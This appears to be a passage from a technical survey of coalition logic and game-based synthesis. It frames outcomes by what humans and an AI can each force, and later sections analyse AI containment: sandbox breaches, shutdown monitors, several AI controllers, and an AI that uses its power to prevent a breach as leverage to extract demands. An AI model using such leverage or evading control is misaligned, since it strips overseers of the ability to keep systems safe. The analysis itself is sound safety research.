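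Alur and colleagues illustrate the gain with a protocol that coordinates how several processors use shared memory. Its designers wanted to exclude deadlocks, in which one processor can never again access a memory cell. An older temporal logic could require only that access always remain possible if all the processors cooperate, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". A system can meet this requirement even if the other processors are able to lock one out forever. ATL can require "adversarial possibility", meaning that the processor can obtain access whatever the others do. In the classification, collaborative possibility is [HA]x and adversarial possibility is [H]x.

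We can still derive the four classes over many steps, because a pair of complete strategies leads to exactly one course of play. We can therefore treat "the power eventually returns" as an outcome x and "the power never returns" as its opposite. But an outcome's class can depend on the time frame. If restarting a grid takes two days whoever does it, "power on tomorrow" is unreachable after a blackout, but "power on eventually" may be human-forceable.

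An outcome's classification can also depend on which conduct the model excludes. Suppose a town can ask an AI for fast service every day, and the AI can refuse every time. "Fast service eventually" is then AI-blockable. Alur and colleagues allow models with *fairness constraints*, which rule out some infinite courses of play. A strong constraint could exclude any course in which the town asks infinitely often but the AI grants the request only finitely often. Humans can then force fast service eventually by asking every day, but only because the modeller has assumed that the AI cannot keep refusing forever.

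For processes that may never end, Pauly distinguished two kinds of long-run power. A coalition is *totally effective* for x if it can guarantee that the process ends with x. It is *partially effective* for x if it can guarantee that the process, should it end, ends with x.

In Pauly's example, a six-member body decides on a law. A committee of members 2, 3 and 4 chooses by majority which of two versions to propose, and then the whole body votes. Member 1, the chairman, breaks ties. If the body rejects a proposal, the committee must make another, possibly the same one. Suppose members 2, 3 and 4 are humans, and members 1, 5 and 6 are AI systems that act together. The humans can propose version 1 every time, so no other version can pass. But the AI systems have half the votes and the tie-break, so they can reject every proposal. The humans are therefore partially but not totally effective for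 version 1. In the four classes, "version 1 passes" is AI-blockable, and "version 2 never passes" is human-forceable.

In some games the two notions are *duals*: humans are totally effective for x exactly when the AI is not partially effective for ¬x. One can then learn what humans can guarantee by checking what the AI cannot. Pauly proved this for games in which, at every step, exactly one side can force any given outcome or its opposite. It can fail when players move simultaneously, as in this game, which ends after one round:

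| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | s₁ | s₂ |
| **Down** | s₃ | s₄ |

Let x be "s₁ or s₄". As in the channel game, every row and every column contains one result in x and one outside it, so x is undetermined. Since play always ends, partial and total effectivity coincide for each player. The row player is therefore not totally effective for x, and the column player is not partially effective for ¬x, so duality fails. When humans and an AI act at the same time, showing that humans cannot guarantee a good ending does not show that the AI can prevent one.

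Pauly also asked which simultaneous games give the players the same powers as some turn-based game. No turn-based game matches the one above. But if s₃ replaces s₄, the lower row contains only s₃, and the game matches one in which the row player either picks s₃ or lets the column player choose between s₁ and s₂. The electricity game has this form, with manual operation as the constant row, so what each side can force does not depend on whether the AI chooses at the same time as the town or after the town has delegated.

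### The cost of checking

*Model checking* means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model. For ATL, Alur and colleagues gave a method that runs in time proportional to both the length of the formula and the number of transitions, counting one transition for each combination of moves in each state. Sorting one outcome into a class takes at most three such checks.

Richer questions take far more computation to answer. The extended language ATL* can combine temporal operators freely, so it can express that something happens infinitely often. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with a carriage that two robots push around a loop with three positions. If the carriage keeps circling, it reaches position 2 infinitely often but never comes to rest in position 0. Checking ATL* formulas can take doubly exponential time, which is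 an exponential of an exponential. If individual players see only part of the state, even checking ordinary ATL formulas is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case. This is a serious limit for models of humans who cannot observe everything an AI does.

Even with the linear bound, checking can take a long time, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of a system's description. A grid with 30 switches, each on or off, has more than a billion states. Alur and colleagues note that the difficulty of checking a fact from such a compact description also depends on the fact. Whether all players together can reach x at the next step is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Whether one of two players can force x may require PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a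 great deal of time, or even harder computations. So [HA]x can be much easier to check than [H]x.

A designer may instead start from a desired distribution of powers and ask whether any game could realise it. This is the *satisfiability* problem, which Pauly proved is PSPACE-complete for coalition logic. If agents could not combine their strategies, the problem would be NP-complete.

### Dropping the standard assumptions

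Standard models of coalition logic assume that every coalition always has an action available (*seriality*), that separate coalitions can always carry out their available actions together (*independence of agents*), and that the actions of all agents together have exactly one result (*determinism*). Li and Ju (2024) argue in *A minimal coalition logic* that all three assumptions are too strong.

One of their examples violates all of them. An earthquake traps Adam and Bob in a laboratory with one gas mask and a damaged container that might leak toxic gas. Each can put on the mask or do nothing, but they cannot both wear it. Whoever wears the mask survives, and anyone without it may die or survive. Once someone has died, neither has any further action in the model.

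Let Adam stand for the humans and Bob for the AI, and let x be "Adam wears the mask". Adam can ensure x by putting the mask on, and Bob can ensure ¬x by putting it on himself. So [H]x and [A]¬x are both true, which the standard laws rule out. Superadditivity fails because the two actions cannot happen together. No pair of actions guarantees the outcome "both survive", so Adam cannot ensure it alone or with Bob. Bob cannot prevent it either, since Adam may survive without the mask.

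Li and Ju show that liveness and both kinds of monotonicity remain valid without the three assumptions, but superadditivity and maximality do not. So only step 2 of the classification's derivation still holds, namely that if humans can force x, humans and the AI together can too. This excludes the two combinations in which [H]x is true and [HA]x is false, so six of the eight combinations are possible instead of four.

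The meaning of "unreachable" also changes when determinism fails. *The Lattice of Coalition Logics between MCL and CL* (2026) contains a small game in which only determinism fails. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, one of two states follows, the first with only p true and the second with only q true. Any other combination leads to a third state, where neither is true. Together the agents can guarantee "p or q", but they can guarantee neither p nor q. Either agent can rule out p by choosing 0. By the three facts, p is unreachable, but it may well happen if both agents choose 1.

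One way to save the standard laws is to redescribe actions as attempts. Adam and Bob can both *try* to take the mask, so independence holds again. Li and Ju object that every action would then count as available, making availability trivial. The redescription also conflicts with determinism, because the result of two people reaching for one mask is uncertain.

The usual way to handle chance events is to add the environment as another player whose choices settle the result. Li and Ju accept that this sometimes makes sense, but they cite a counterexample from the logician Marek Sergot. If two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems odd to think that nature did something to help break it.

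Adding nature as a third player also changes the classification. Superadditivity still holds, so [H]x and [A]¬x exclude each other, but maximality now applies to humans, the AI and nature together. An outcome such as "the solar plant meets tomorrow's demand" may depend on the weather, so that humans and the AI together cannot guarantee it and the AI alone cannot block it. All three facts are then false, so a model that includes chance in this way needs a fifth class.

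The three assumptions can hold or fail in eight combinations. Li and Ju (2024), in *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism*, gave complete axioms for logics that keep only some of them. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, then proved representation theorems for all eight combinations when there are exactly two agents. The laws of forcing are therefore known for one human party and one AI, whichever assumptions a modeller accepts. With three or more agents, their conditions for actual powers no longer suffice, because the powers of overlapping coalitions must also fit together. The 2026 paper leaves the search for general conditions to future work.

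## Winning alone, winning with help, or losing: games in system design, 2007–2024

Engineers who build controllers and robots encounter these classes in practice. In *reactive synthesis*, a designer specifies what a system should achieve, and an algorithm searches for a strategy that achieves it whatever the environment does. The environment is everything the system does not control, such as users, other programs or traffic. If no such strategy exists, the classical method gives the designer no strategy at all, even when the system could succeed in a harmless environment.

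Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, asked how a system should act in such cases. The setting is a graph in which each state belongs to one of two players, and the owner of the current state picks the next one. A state is *winning* for player 1 if player 1 has a strategy that achieves the goal from there against every strategy of player 2. It is *cooperatively winning* if the two players together can achieve the goal from there. If player 1 is the humans and player 2 is the AI, the goal is human-forceable from the winning states, AI-blockable from states that are cooperatively winning but not winning, and unreachable from all others.

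Faella gave two reasons to plan for states where player 1 cannot force a win. Player 2 may not be trying to stop player 1. An operating system's scheduler, for example, shares a computer among applications that are not designed to defeat it. The model may also give player 2 moves that a real opponent lacks.

### A graph with five states

Suppose a town has lost power. In state s₀, the people either hand the restart to an AI or send a crew to the plant. The AI can restore power or ruin the equipment for good. The crew can restart the grid by hand or come back without restarting it.

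| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (town decides) | humans | s₁, s₂ |
| s₁ (AI has the controls) | AI | g, t |
| s₂ (crew at the plant) | humans | g, s₀ |
| g (power is back) | nobody | none |
| t (equipment ruined) | nobody | none |

To find the states from which humans can force g, we start with g and keep adding states. In *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016), each step adds a state where the humans move if at least one move leads into the set built so far, and a state where the AI moves if every move does.

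1. Start with {g}.
2. Add s₂, because the crew can restart the grid.
3. Add s₀, because the town can send the crew.
4. Stop. The AI's state s₁ stays out because the AI can move to t, and t stays out because nothing leads from it to g.

The final set, {g, s₂, s₀}, is called the *attractor* of g. A second pass finds the cooperatively winning states by treating every state as if the humans owned it. It adds s₁ and s₂ to g in the first step and s₀ in the second, leaving out only t.

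If nobody in the crew can restart the grid by hand any more, the move from s₂ to g disappears. No human state then has a move to g, and the AI can still move from s₁ to t, so the first pass stops immediately with {g}. The second pass adds s₁, then s₀, then s₂. The town can still get its power back from all three states, but only if the AI restores it.

| State | With the move from s₂ to g | Without it |
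|---|---|---|
| g | human-forceable | human-forceable |
| s₀ | human-forceable | AI-blockable (both-needed) |
| s₁ | AI-blockable (AI-controlled) | AI-blockable (AI-controlled) |
| s₂ | human-forceable | AI-blockable (both-needed) |
| t | unreachable | unreachable |

At s₁ the AI alone decides whether power returns. After the deletion, it cannot force power to return from s₀ or s₂, because the humans can move back and forth between those two states forever.

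When players take turns, one player or the other can force a win from each state, just as in games of fixed length. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves this for every turn-based game on a finite graph in which one player tries to reach a set of target states. From any state outside the attractor, the AI can keep play outside it forever, because the algorithm would otherwise have added that state.

### Strategies that do not give up

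Classical synthesis treats all strategies from a losing state as equally bad. After the deletion, circling between s₀ and s₂ forever would therefore be as good as asking the AI for help by handing over the controls. Faella compared strategies by *dominance*. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds whenever the other does and also succeeds in at least one case where the other fails. A strategy is *admissible* if no strategy dominates it. Handing over the controls dominates circling because it succeeds against an AI that restores power, while circling never succeeds. Faella used a result from Dietmar Berwanger's 2007 study of admissibility in infinite games to show that admissible strategies always exist.

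Checking a strategy against all its rivals would be laborious. Faella proved that it is enough to check two properties, which concern the *histories*, or finite sequences of states, that can arise while player 1 follows the strategy:

- A strategy is *strongly winning* if it forces the goal after every such history from which player 1 can force it.
- A strategy is *cooperatively strongly winning* if, after every such history from which both players together could achieve the goal, it still achieves the goal against at least one strategy of player 2.

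The theorem is that a strategy is admissible exactly when it has both properties.

To see why the two properties are enough, suppose that strategy S has both, and that a rival R succeeds against some opponent where S fails. At the last point the two plays share, player 1 must be the one moving, since the opponent is the same in both. Player 1 cannot force the goal from there, because S would then have done so. An opponent could therefore still defeat R after R's next move. But success is possible from this point, since R achieved it, so S must still succeed against some opponent after its own next move. We can therefore construct an opponent who plays as before up to the shared point, then defeats R if player 1 makes R's move and helps S succeed if player 1 makes S's. S succeeds against this opponent and R fails, so R does not dominate S.

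Conversely, if S lacks one of the properties, then after some history either S may fail although player 1 could have forced the goal, or S cannot reach the goal although another strategy could with the other player's cooperation. Replacing S with a better strategy only from that history onwards gives a strategy that dominates S.

To find an admissible strategy for goals like "reach g", Faella's procedure computes the winning states and a winning strategy, deletes player 1's other moves in those states, and then finds a cooperatively winning strategy in the remaining game. If the crew can restart the grid, the resulting strategy sends the crew. Handing the restart to the AI at s₀ is then inadmissible, because that can fail and sending the crew can't. If the crew can't restart the grid, the strategy hands the controls to the AI.

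A designer could instead assume that player 2 moves at random and maximise the probability of success. Faella rejected this as a general criterion. In one example, two strategies both succeed with probability 1 against a random opponent, but only one of them succeeds against a hostile opponent. In another, the goal is to return to a certain state infinitely often. Every strategy has probability 0 of doing so against a random opponent, so the criterion ranks trying to return and giving up equally, whereas dominance ranks trying higher.

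Admissibility still counts both circling forever and ending in t as failure. The difference could matter to the town, which may later train a new crew if it keeps circling.

### Levels of cooperation

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) reported that nobody had actively followed up on Faella's work. It contrasted best-effort strategies, which raise the chances of success in a friendly environment, with robust synthesis, which aims for the best possible result in the worst case.

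A year later, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) addressed a related problem in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*. Designers often specify a system by assumptions A about its environment and guarantees G that it must meet if the assumptions hold. A system can satisfy "if A then G", written A → G, by making A false. In their example, a flight stabiliser adds small forces to the pilot's inputs and guarantees a smooth flight if those inputs are well-behaved. It could meet this specification by provoking the pilot into behaving badly.

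A *cooperation level* describes what a system achieves alone and what it leaves possible with the environment's help. The system *enforces* a condition if the condition holds however the environment behaves. It *keeps the condition open* if, at every point play can reach, the environment could still act in a way that makes the condition true. Bloem and colleagues considered seven requirements: to enforce A, G or A → G, and to keep open A, G, A → G, or A and G together. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

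Most of these are duplicates, because some requirements imply others. A system that enforces a condition also keeps it open. A system that enforces both A and A → G enforces G. If it enforces A → G and keeps A open, it keeps A and G open together, since any continuation that satisfies A also satisfies G. Applying all such rules leaves 15 distinct combinations:

| What the system enforces | Distinct combinations | Number |
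|---|---|---|
| A | A alone; A while keeping G open; A and G | 3 |
| A → G, but not A | A → G alone; also keeping G open; also keeping A open; G; G while keeping A open | 5 |
| neither | keeping open nothing; A → G; G; A; A and A → G separately; A and G separately; A and G together | 7 |

One of the 15 demands nothing at all, so the hierarchy has 14 levels.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate some of them with an IT provider that must respond when a customer's computer breaks. It can deliver a new computer, or send a technician who fixes the old one and brings free printing supplies. The contract assumes that roadblocks eventually clear and that a technician who can get through eventually succeeds. But the provider itself can block the road. If it does so and delivers nothing, it satisfies only A → G. If it sends the technician and leaves the road clear, it also leaves A possible. If it keeps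 delivering new computers while blocking the road, it enforces G but makes A impossible. Neither of these last two policies ranks above the other, since one favours the assumptions and the other the guarantees, but delivering new computers without blocking the road is better than both.

Keeping an outcome open is more demanding than joint reachability. In the five-state graph without the crew's restart, power is jointly reachable from s₀, but no human strategy keeps it open. Power can return only if the humans move to s₁, but the AI may then move to t, after which power cannot return. Bloem and colleagues left mere initial reachability out of their main hierarchy because they considered it too weak a goal, since a single favourable course of events satisfies it. A version of the hierarchy that includes it and the condition "A or G" has 77 levels.

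The system can also move up the hierarchy while it runs. Suppose it can meet its guarantees only by asking the environment at least once to carry out a series of actions, and A requires the environment to carry them out correctly. The system cannot force the environment to do so, but once the environment has done so, the system can avoid asking again and reach a higher level than it could enforce at the start. The synthesis method of Bloem and colleagues builds a system that takes every such opportunity, changing level only finitely often and always upwards. The method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does standard synthesis from the same kind of specification.

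### Over-optimistic robots

Robot designers returned to best-effort strategies because a robot often shares its workspace with people who can interfere. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves that a best-effort strategy always exists for tasks that end after finitely many steps. The proof starts with any strategy and repairs it wherever it could do better.

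In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) added an energy requirement to each of the robot's actions, and the robot tries to reach its goal using the least total energy. They call a state *pending* if the robot can reach the goal from it only when the environment behaves in certain ways. Admissible strategies still always exist, but they may have to depend on earlier states, and Faella's theorem no longer holds.

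In a small example from Muvvala and colleagues, a safe strategy reaches the goal using at most 10 units of energy, whatever the environment does. A gamble reaches it using 1 unit if the environment cooperates, but otherwise may never reach it. The safe strategy dominates the gamble when only success counts, but not when energy use also counts, because the gamble uses less energy if the environment cooperates. Both strategies are then admissible, so a robot that is only required to play an admissible strategy may give up certain success in the hope of saving energy. They call such strategies overly optimistic.

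Their remedy is the *admissible winning* strategy, which is admissible and also forces the goal whenever the robot can. They compared it with strategies that are only admissible in a grid world where a robot and another agent take turns to move. In one layout, the robot needed a budget of at least 12 steps to guarantee reaching its goal, because it had to take a detour. With a budget of 5, it had only an admissible strategy that relied on the other agent's cooperation. In a second layout, the robot could force its goal from the start, yet one admissible strategy moved west into a pending state. The admissible winning strategy moved north and would take a shortcut if the other agent stayed out of the way.

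A robot arm also had to build an arch from two supports and a top while a human could move blocks back to their starting positions. No winning strategy exists, since the human can always undo the work. An admissible strategy did exist for a budget of 13, and under it the arm kept trying to build the arch.

The remedy protects only a robot that can already force its goal. In a pending state, where the robot can reach its goal only with the other party's help, an admissible winning strategy has to meet no requirement beyond admissibility. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024) proved in *Admissibility Over Winning* that any move from one pending state to another belongs to some admissible strategy. Admissibility therefore rules out giving up when the other party can block the goal, but it gives almost no other guidance.

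Muvvala and Lahijanian therefore ranked three ways for the robot to act. If the robot can force the goal, it does so, while taking advantage of any cooperation. If it can't, it looks for a strategy that has some chance of success and never enters a state from which the goal is unreachable. If no such strategy exists, it assumes that the human will not make the moves that ruin the task, and plans for the worst of the human's remaining moves. In the five-state graph without the crew's restart, the only way to be sure of avoiding t is to circle, which never succeeds. To have any chance of success, the town would have to hand over the controls and risk reaching t.

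In one case study, a robot had to dry an object and then arrange it with another, while a human could move the object beyond the robot's reach. At first the robot could succeed only if the human did not do this, so it went straight for the object and grasped it. From then on it had a strategy that kept the task possible whatever the human did, and it waited for a chance to finish. The opening strategies also included going to a different object and relying on the human to carry the first one to a drying place. The model had 11,272 states before the task was added, and computing each type of strategy took between 0.3 and 25 seconds.

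Their second case study, noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), shows that the choice of goal matters too. If the robot has to win, its opponent can always prevent this. When the robot moved second under this goal, almost every available move counted as admissible, and the robot could only wait for its opponent to make a mistake. If a draw also counts as success, the robot can force the goal with a strategy that still leaves the opponent room for error.

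*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) developed this idea for a series of increasingly demanding goals. At any moment each goal is *enforceable*, *pending* or *unsatisfiable*, which matches the three classes that occur in turn-based games. The paper's strategies force the most demanding enforceable goal and keep harder goals possible as far as that allows.

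In their example, a robot must clean an office and should also clean a laboratory if possible, preferably before the office. The laboratory lies behind gates that the building manager can close. If the robot goes there first, the manager may lock it in, and the office will stay dirty. So the robot guarantees a clean office by going there first, on a route that avoids the gates, and then cleans the laboratory if the gates are open.

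### Experiments since 2025

In this research the "system" is a machine, and the other party is its environment, which in robotics often includes a person. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) reports that many designers treat people as a source of uncertainty, while others model them explicitly as adversaries, collaborators or agents with uncertain behaviour. None of the studies here considers an AI that might withhold its help from humans. The theorems still apply if we swap the roles, because they depend only on who can make which moves. The observed behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way, since an AI may respond to people differently from how people respond to a robot.

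*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) presents case studies of a robot that mixes drinks while a human sometimes takes away the object it needs. In one run, the human removed an object just before the robot could grasp it. The model allowed the human to interfere with only one object at a time, so the robot could safely fetch another in the meantime. When the human later took the last ingredient, the robot had nothing else to do and waited for its return. The limit on interference thus let the robot continue with part of its work, but the human could still hold up the rest.

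A robot can also ask for help. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) computes which patterns of human behaviour would let the robot achieve its goal, along with robot strategies that succeed whenever the human keeps to such a pattern. The robot adapts its own moves to what the human is doing. It asks the human to change course if a move would make its task impossible, or if the human departs from the helpful patterns more often than a set threshold allows. The robot is guaranteed to succeed only if the human eventually complies, so the human can still block the goal.

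Gitelson and colleagues tried this with a physical robot arm that took turns with a person to place blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot's goal was to repeatedly reach an arrangement with at least four cells filled and no two blocks adjacent, while the person's goal was to fill a diagonal. Blocks in the four corners and the centre satisfy both goals. A robot that kept trying to build a different arrangement could get stuck forever, so it had to detect the diagonal and build around it. If the person kept obstructing every suitable arrangement, a display suggested which block to remove.

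They also ran ten simulations of each setting in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game used to study cooperation. The robot and a simulated human each had a private soup recipe. When the recipes were identical, the robot never needed to make a request. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, the two took turns, and at a threshold of 7% each got its own soup about half the time. When one soup could satisfy both, the robot got a soup that met its own recipe in more than 70% of runs, even if it seldom made requests. With more frequent requests, up to 95% of runs satisfied both recipes. The simulated human followed a fixed probabilistic strategy for its recipe, so these figures do not show how often real people, or an AI with its own aims, would go along with such requests.

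## What each party can do about an outcome and its opposite

The four classes depend on whether humans can force x and whether the AI can force ¬x. They leave out whether humans can force ¬x, which can matter more. If x is "the AI system keeps running", a town may be able to force x by maintaining the power supply but be unable to switch the system off.

### The four positions of one coalition

In *Beyond Ability*, Wang asks whether a coalition C can force x and whether it can force ¬x. The two answers give four positions:

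| Position | [C]x | [C]¬x | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | yes | yes | a player whose choice alone decides x |
| Positive determination | yes | no | a monitor who can trigger an emergency shutdown |
| Adverse determination | no | yes | a member of a board that needs unanimous consent |
| Full inability | no | no | one player in matching pennies |

In the shutdown example, x is "an emergency shutdown occurs". Each of several monitors can trigger the shutdown, so any one of them can force x. None can force ¬x alone, because another monitor may still trigger it. In the board example, x is "the motion passes". Each member can force ¬x by refusing consent, but cannot force x without everyone else.

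A few weeks earlier, in *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) studied plain inability, which means only that C cannot force x. A board member and a player in matching pennies are both unable in this sense, but only the player is fully unable, because the board member can veto x.

If one party has full control, meaning it can force both x and ¬x, the other has full inability, meaning it can force neither. For example, if humans can force x, the AI cannot force ¬x, and if humans can force ¬x, the AI cannot force x. The converse does not hold. In the channel game, where humans send on one of two channels while an AI listens on one, both parties have full inability, so neither has full control.

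The converse holds if the game is determined for both x and ¬x. In that case, humans can force x whenever the AI cannot force ¬x, and they can force ¬x whenever the AI cannot force x.

### Nested outcomes

Wang also proves that each position is *order-convex*. This means if a coalition has the same position on a narrow outcome and on a broader one that includes it, the coalition has that position on every outcome in between.

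Suppose an AI has full inability about whether a power cut lasts less than an hour, and also about whether it lasts less than a week. Then it has full inability about whether the cut lasts less than a day. If it could guarantee less than a day, it could guarantee less than a week, and if it could guarantee a day or more, it could guarantee an hour or more. Both contradict our assumptions.

An inspector could therefore check two limits and skip everything between them. This works only for nested outcomes. An inspector who knows what an AI can do about the length of a power cut can't infer what it can do about the number of homes that lose power.

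Broadening an outcome makes it easier to force and its opposite harder to force, so it can change a coalition's position only in some directions. A coalition with full inability can move to positive determination, but not to adverse determination or full control.

### A new operator without new expressive power

Wang adds an operator for full inability, FI, to coalition logic. For a coalition C, FI_C(x) means ¬[C]x ∧ ¬[C]¬x. Since this longer formula can always replace the operator, the extended language expresses nothing that coalition logic can't. Wang uses the replacement to show that the extended logic has a complete set of axioms and adds no new theorems in the old language.

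Replacing the operator with its definition can make formulas very long, because x appears twice in the definition. With 20 nested operators, the innermost formula would appear more than a million times. Wang avoids this by storing each subformula once, so deciding whether a formula is satisfiable stays PSPACE-complete, as in ordinary coalition logic. The new operator is useful because it gives a short name to a combination worth discussing.

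### Nine combinations for humans and an AI

A coalition and its opponents cannot force opposite outcomes, a law Wang calls *regularity*. So there are three possibilities for the pair [H]x and [A]¬x: humans can force x, the AI can force ¬x, or neither can. There are also three for the pair [H]¬x and [A]x: humans can force ¬x, the AI can force x, or neither can. Together these give nine combinations.

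Counting by positions also gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 pairs. If humans have full control, the AI must have full inability. If humans have positive determination, the AI has positive determination or full inability. If humans have adverse determination, the AI has adverse determination or full inability. If humans have full inability, the AI can have any of the four positions. Wang lists these restrictions for a coalition and its opponents but does not tabulate the pairs.

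All nine can occur. In the table, "either" means that each party can do it alone.

| Who can force x | Who can force ¬x | Example of x | Class of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans | humans | slow service, in the electricity game | human-forceable |
| either | neither | power on, in the electricity game | human-forceable |
| humans | neither | message passes, if humans can also send a courier | human-forceable |
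| neither | either | fast service, in the electricity game | AI-blockable (**both-needed**), or unreachable |
| neither | AI | message passes, if the AI can also switch off its receiver | AI-blockable (**both-needed**) |
| AI | AI | message passes, if the AI sees the humans' channel first | AI-blockable (**AI-controlled**) |
| neither | humans | message passes, if humans can also stay silent | undetermined |
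| AI | neither | message passes, if the AI can also listen on both channels | undetermined |
| neither | neither | message passes, in the original channel game | undetermined |

The courier example shows how to check a row. Humans can force the message to pass by sending a courier, who always arrives. They cannot force it to fail, because the AI may be listening on whichever channel they use. The AI can force neither outcome, because humans may use the channel it is not listening on, in which case the message fails, or send the courier, in which case it passes.

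Each of the three large classes covers three rows, which can differ substantially. Humans can prevent some undetermined outcomes, the AI can guarantee others, and neither party can settle the rest alone. Among the outcomes that humans can force, they can also force the opposite of "slow service" but not of "power on".

Two of the rows each contain a special case. Either party can trivially force ¬x if x is unreachable, and x if x is inevitable. Counting these cases separately gives eleven combinations.

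If the game is determined for both x and ¬x, only four of the nine remain:

- humans control x;
- the AI controls x;
- either party can force x;
- either party can block x.

These are the only possibilities when the parties take turns and see every earlier move. They are also the only ones in the electricity game, which has no gaps. In any such game, one party has full control exactly when the other has full inability, and if one party has a one-sided position, the other has the same one.

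Another way to see how the combinations arise is to start with basic facts that a single party decides. Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control*, give each player a set of variables that the player can freely make true or false, with every variable belonging to exactly one player. Suppose humans have one switch and an AI has another:

- "The humans' switch is on" is under human control.
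- "The AI's switch is on" is under AI control.
- Either party can force "at least one switch is on".
- Either party can block "both switches are on".
- Neither party can force "the switches match" or its opposite.

So dividing the switches between the parties does not divide control of every outcome in the same way. The other four combinations cannot occur when each party has only two actions. Suppose, for example, that humans can force x and neither party can force ¬x. One row of the table then contains only x, and the other row must also contain an x, or humans could force ¬x. The column with that x contains only x, so the AI can force x too.

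### Does containing an AI require full inability?

Wang suggests that a secure sandbox may require an AI to have full inability about critical safety facts. If b is "a breach occurs", this means the AI can force neither b nor ¬b. An AI that cannot force b but can force ¬b might use that power as leverage, for instance by threatening to stop preventing a breach unless people meet its demands.

The AI's leverage depends on what humans can do. If humans can also force ¬b, the threat gives the AI no leverage, because they can prevent the breach themselves. By regularity, the AI then cannot force b either. The condition [H]¬b therefore addresses both worries, whether or not the AI can also prevent a breach.

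| Who can prevent a breach | Does the AI have full inability about it? | Can humans keep things safe without the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| either party | no | yes |
| only humans | yes | yes |
| only the AI | no | no |
| neither party | yes, unless the AI can force a breach | no |

Requiring full inability wrongly rules out the arrangement in the first row, where humans and the AI can each prevent a breach, and can wrongly allow the one in the last row, where nobody can. Wang acknowledges the second problem, noting that full inability does not guarantee safety by itself, and recommends combining it with powers for trusted supervisors, constraints on the environment or external verification.

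Meeting the requirement can also remove safeguards. If the AI is one of the monitors that can trigger an emergency shutdown, it has positive determination about the shutdown. Giving it full inability would mean removing its trigger, so a shutdown would depend on the remaining monitors. If a dangerous valve opens only when a human and an AI both turn a key, the AI can keep the valve shut, so this arrangement also fails the requirement. Taking away the AI's key would meet the requirement but remove a check on human mistakes.

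The same difficulty arises with several AI systems. If a group has full inability, so does each of its members, but systems that can settle nothing separately may be able to settle a great deal together. Wang therefore defines a system as *k-robust* for x if every coalition of at most k agents has full inability about x.

Suppose a valve opens when at least q of five AI controllers vote to open it. A coalition needs q members to force the valve open and 6 − q members to force it to stay shut. If q is 3, no coalition of one or two controllers can force either outcome, so the system is 2-robust. If q is 5, a single controller can keep the valve shut, so the system is not 1-robust. Yet if the danger is an open valve, q = 5 is safer, because all five controllers would have to vote to open it.

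Full inability is more suitable when the harm lies in the AI deciding the matter at all. For example, people may want an AI to be unable to guarantee either result of an election. Full inability also has an advantage in the shutdown case, because an AI that can force a shutdown can block continued operation. Whether to accept that power depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed one. Requiring full inability for every critical fact would rule out letting the AI act as a safeguard, however those harms compare.

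### Inability and influence

An AI with full inability can still influence the outcome. In the channel game, the AI's choice decides whether the message passes, whichever channel the humans use. Wang makes a similar point about matching pennies, where each player has full inability but still matters to what the two can do together. Later in the paper, however, Wang suggests that a coalition with full inability is strategically irrelevant to the outcome and cannot be held responsible for it. The channel game is a counterexample to the claim of irrelevance and makes the claim about responsibility doubtful.

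Troquard and colleagues have a separate operator for what a coalition could bring about if everyone else kept to their current choices. By that standard, the AI in the channel game can always change the result. They also call a coalition *alpha effective* for x if it can force x, and *beta effective* for x if, for every combination of the others' actions, it has some action that yields x.

In the channel game, the AI is alpha effective for neither "the message passes" nor "the message fails", but it is beta effective for both. It therefore goes from full inability to full control if it can observe or reliably predict the humans' channel. A designer who relies on the AI's full inability has to be sure that it can neither observe nor reliably predict that channel.

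The AI fails to be beta effective for x exactly when some human action prevents x whatever the AI does, which is [H]¬x. It fails to be beta effective for ¬x exactly when [H]x holds. So an AI that perfectly predicts the humans' action can still force neither x nor ¬x exactly when humans have full control. In that case, the designer need not worry about the AI's ability to predict.

### What an action leaves open

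The combinations in the table do not show whether humans with full control can hand a decision to the AI. In the earlier warehouse gate example, if the senior robot stands for the humans and the junior one for the AI, the humans have full control and the AI has full inability whether or not delegation works.

*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) distinguishes a coalition's actual powers from its *alpha powers*. Each actual power is the exact set of results that one of the coalition's actions leaves possible. The alpha powers are all the outcomes the coalition can force.

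| Senior robot's action | Results left possible if delegation works | Results left possible if delegation is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Open | open | open |
| Close | closed | closed |
| Delegate | open or closed | closed |

The outcome "open or closed" is an alpha power of the senior robot in both versions, but an actual power only if delegation works.

We can work out the alpha powers from the actual powers by adding every broader outcome, but we can't recover the actual powers from the alpha powers, as the gate shows. Formulas of coalition logic can't express the difference either, because their truth depends only on what coalitions can force.

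Goranko and Enqvist (2018), in *Socially Friendly and Group Protecting Coalition Logics*, proposed a language for detecting it. They wanted to describe agents who pursue their own goals while leaving others room to pursue theirs. The formula [C](x; y₁, …, yₖ) means that C has a single collective action that guarantees x and still lets the other agents bring about any one of y₁ to yₖ. For the gate, [H](⊤; open, closed) is true only if delegation works. Because ⊤ is always true, the humans need not guarantee anything in particular.

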